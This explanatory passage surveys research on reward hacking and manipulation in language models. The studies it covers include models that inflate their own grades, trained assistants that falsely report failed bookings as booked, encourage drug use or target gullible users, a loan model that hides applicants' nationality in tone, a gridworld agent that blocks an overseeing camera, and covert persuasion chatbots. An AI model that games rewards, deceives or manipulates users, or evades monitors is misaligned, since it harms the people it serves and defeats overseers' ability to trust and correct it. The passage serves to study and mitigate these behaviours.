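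The fall in quality is weaker evidence than the rise in grades. The selfgrade reward doesn't depend on the answer, so training did not encourage good summaries. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but Mistral may have kept an ability it already had, since this condition did not reward correct arithmetic. The experiment covers two small models, which could cheat only by reporting a higher grade.

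### From flattery to tampering

Anthropic's 2024 reward-tampering experiments tested whether a model that learns to flatter will go on to interfere more seriously with its reward. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the experiments used carefully designed sequences of training tasks, and serious tampering occurred only in very rare cases.

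Later studies found models exploiting faulty rewards without such a sequence. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four small gridworlds. Training raised the observed reward but did not improve performance on the intended measure, and sometimes made it worse. The models were good enough at the start to find a routine that earned reward, and they settled into it before discovering the safe one. The problem persisted with larger models and with prompts that encouraged exploration. The four worlds did not include the tomato garden, where an agent can falsify its own observations, so the training results show models learning the wrong task rather than tampering with an input.

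*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) cites developers' reports that recent frontier models still exploit flaws in their rewards, sometimes causing real-world incidents. The paper also tests a common remedy, subtracting reward when a monitor detects cheating. The models stopped the cheating the monitor detected but still learned the cheating it missed. The paper's alternative uses the monitor's warnings to control how the network learns and leaves the reward unchanged, so that training doesn't teach the model to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

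### Users whose feedback can be gamed

Williams and colleagues studied models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Other language models played the users, starting from about 128,000 different situations. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and used the new version in the next round. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case, except in some of the advice conversations.

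| Setting | What raises the simulated user's rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful that the user wants to do | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking has failed | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
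| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinions | Agree even with extreme opinions |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The experimenters found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The value input has a different problem in each setting. A user who wrongly believes her flight is booked gives a corrupt rating because she doesn't know what the assistant did. In the advice setting, the assistant changes what the user does and how she feels, and her later rating may accurately report her improved mood.

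In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users were "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. When only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and to give everyone else sound advice. This targeting can earn more reward than treating everyone the same way. If harmful encouragement earns 1 from a gameable user and 0 from anyone else, and sound advice earns the reverse, then giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98 and encouraging everyone averages 0.02, while only a model that tells the two groups apart can average 1.

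The backgrounds of gameable simulated users gave the model clues that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model still learned to target these users when the experimenters removed the statement that they were gullible. A model is less likely to target paid raters in this way, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the test scores, which could make a harmful model look safer.

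Another remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to mislead users by discouraging them from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed many of the worst conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

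The main limitation is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, and they used a language model to judge most of the behaviour. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it and can be identified from their conversations, but not how common such users are. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, did not significantly increase the harm, although a longer horizon can in theory increase the reward from influence. Williams and colleagues think their training method was too unstable to test this properly.

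### What real users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar incentive in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They used automated classifiers to find exchanges that might disempower a user by giving her false beliefs, replacing her value judgments, or leading her to act against her values. One example is an assistant that writes every message someone sends to a romantic partner. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

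The approval rates came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three types received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average, and the pattern was similar across subjects. Approval was well below average when users had apparently acted on the assistant's judgments or scripts, and these users often expressed regret. But it was above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

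Training a model directly on these ratings might reward it for disempowering people. The comparison doesn't show that the risky part of a conversation caused the approval, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and the classifiers make mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a system that stands in for human raters during training. They wrote 360 conversations meant to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best from increasingly large groups. Choosing from larger groups did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. On these artificial conversations, at least, the preference model did not show the bias that the users' ratings suggest, but it did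 not correct the problem either.

The share of risky conversations in the rated sample grew over the year. The models may have learned the behaviour, but users may instead have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to training or to any particular model.

An experiment offers firmer evidence that people can prefer an assistant that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Those who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard arguments against it. This suggests that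 training a model on user ratings could encourage it to mislead, though the model in this experiment did so because it was instructed to. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the model much less effective at promoting them.

### How far a system can move opinion

An incentive to influence people matters more if a system can do it well, and current systems can in conversations meant to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. In a test with real money, AI raised nearly three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did. Much of the advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, because coached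 experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested.

In ordinary conversations, people usually want help with something else, which leaves less room for persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers told the chatbot to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot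 for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a scale of support | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

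The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the experimenters added economic news and suggested topics to the site. But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open chatbots' effects. The covert instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives about 0.07 standard deviations per person reached, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

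Even so, people were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. When Velez and colleagues used another model to estimate how much users would like the replies, the covert replies scored higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training on user satisfaction might therefore discourage a chatbot from arguing forcefully against people's opinions, but it could still encourage the flattery and agreement that the simulated users rewarded.

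The experiment measured what a chatbot can do when instructed to persuade. The chatbot had not been trained to shift opinions, and such training can make models more persuasive. The experiment also covered only one fairly obscure policy, and the participants knew they were in a study. In a related test, the same platform steered people who were paid to discuss social media. Their views of social media moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a smaller effect remained three weeks later. An assistant may therefore have more influence on subjects that people ask about than on those it has to bring up itself.

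### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Developers can try to remove the incentive instead of detecting its results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a way to do this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of counting the rewards that an action leads to later, MONA scores an action at step $i$ only by

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

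where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to make preparations, but only those that look sensible to the overseer in advance. It has nothing to gain by setting up a trick that pays at a later step.

They prove this with a causal influence diagram. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Decoupled approval also uses judgments made in advance, but MONA doesn't need to ask the overseer about an action drawn separately from the one the agent takes.

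Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary training, giving both methods the same scores. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA received lower observed rewards, but its code did better on independent tests.

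In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to approve the loan. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's as a cause for concern. Swapping the nationalities sharply reduced this model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not change its score.

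The third setting was a gridworld. The agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, after which a camera ended the episode. If the agent blocked the camera, it could push in a second box and earn another 1. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01, so blocking the camera increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports released results for a neural network agent. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases. After MONA, it cheated in none and did the intended task in 99.9%.

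These results depend on how the overseer forms a judgment. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the overseer's approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent learned to influence that copy through tone, and the cheating returned. The overseer has to judge an action by whether it looks good beforehand, because approval based on results brings back the incentive to manipulate those results.

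The gridworld agent also had a perfect overseer, which real projects lack. Heath replaced it with trained classifiers. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the low figure may be due to too little training and doesn't show how much a learned overseer would reduce performance.

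Cohen's objection to approval methods applies to MONA even with a good overseer, because the agent can't learn plans whose value people fail to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that experts at first took for a mistake. In early 2025, Farquhar's team advised developers to rely on better monitoring for current systems and to keep MONA for systems whose cheating people can't reliably detect.

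MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A model that flatters a user in a single reply gets its reward at once, and so does a booking assistant that falsely reports success. In the simulated-user experiments, MONA would be most relevant to the advice setting, where the assistant encourages a harmful action in one message and benefits from the user's mood in a later one.

### Evidence of a deliberate aim

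Williams and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate manipulation by letting a trained therapy model write private reasoning before it replied. In some of this reasoning, the model described manipulating or deceiving users, but nearly always said this was for their own good. Training had not rewarded any written reasoning, yet the model reliably justified the behaviour that training had rewarded. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, so the manipulative plans and kind motives in it do not establish what caused the behaviour.

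The loan experiment gives another reason for caution, because the model probably didn't hide nationality to avoid the monitor that penalised any mention of it, although it appeared to. In one run, the experimenters accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. The experimenters think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The hidden signal was still a learned behaviour, and using nationality did raise the reward.

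Good behaviour can be misleading in the same way. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, an agent can disable a switch that lets a supervisor interrupt it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well for leaving the switch alone, but its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

Researchers could get better evidence of an aim by changing, after training, which action raises the feedback. A model that has only learned a habit should keep using its old method even when it no longer works. If the model instead switched to an unfamiliar method as soon as it learned that doing so would raise its score, its behavior would be harder to explain as habit. Africa and Ting also raise the possibility that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, because the grades could influence whether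 developers deploy it. The models they tested did inflate their summary grades in that condition, but ordinary overconfidence explains this just as well.
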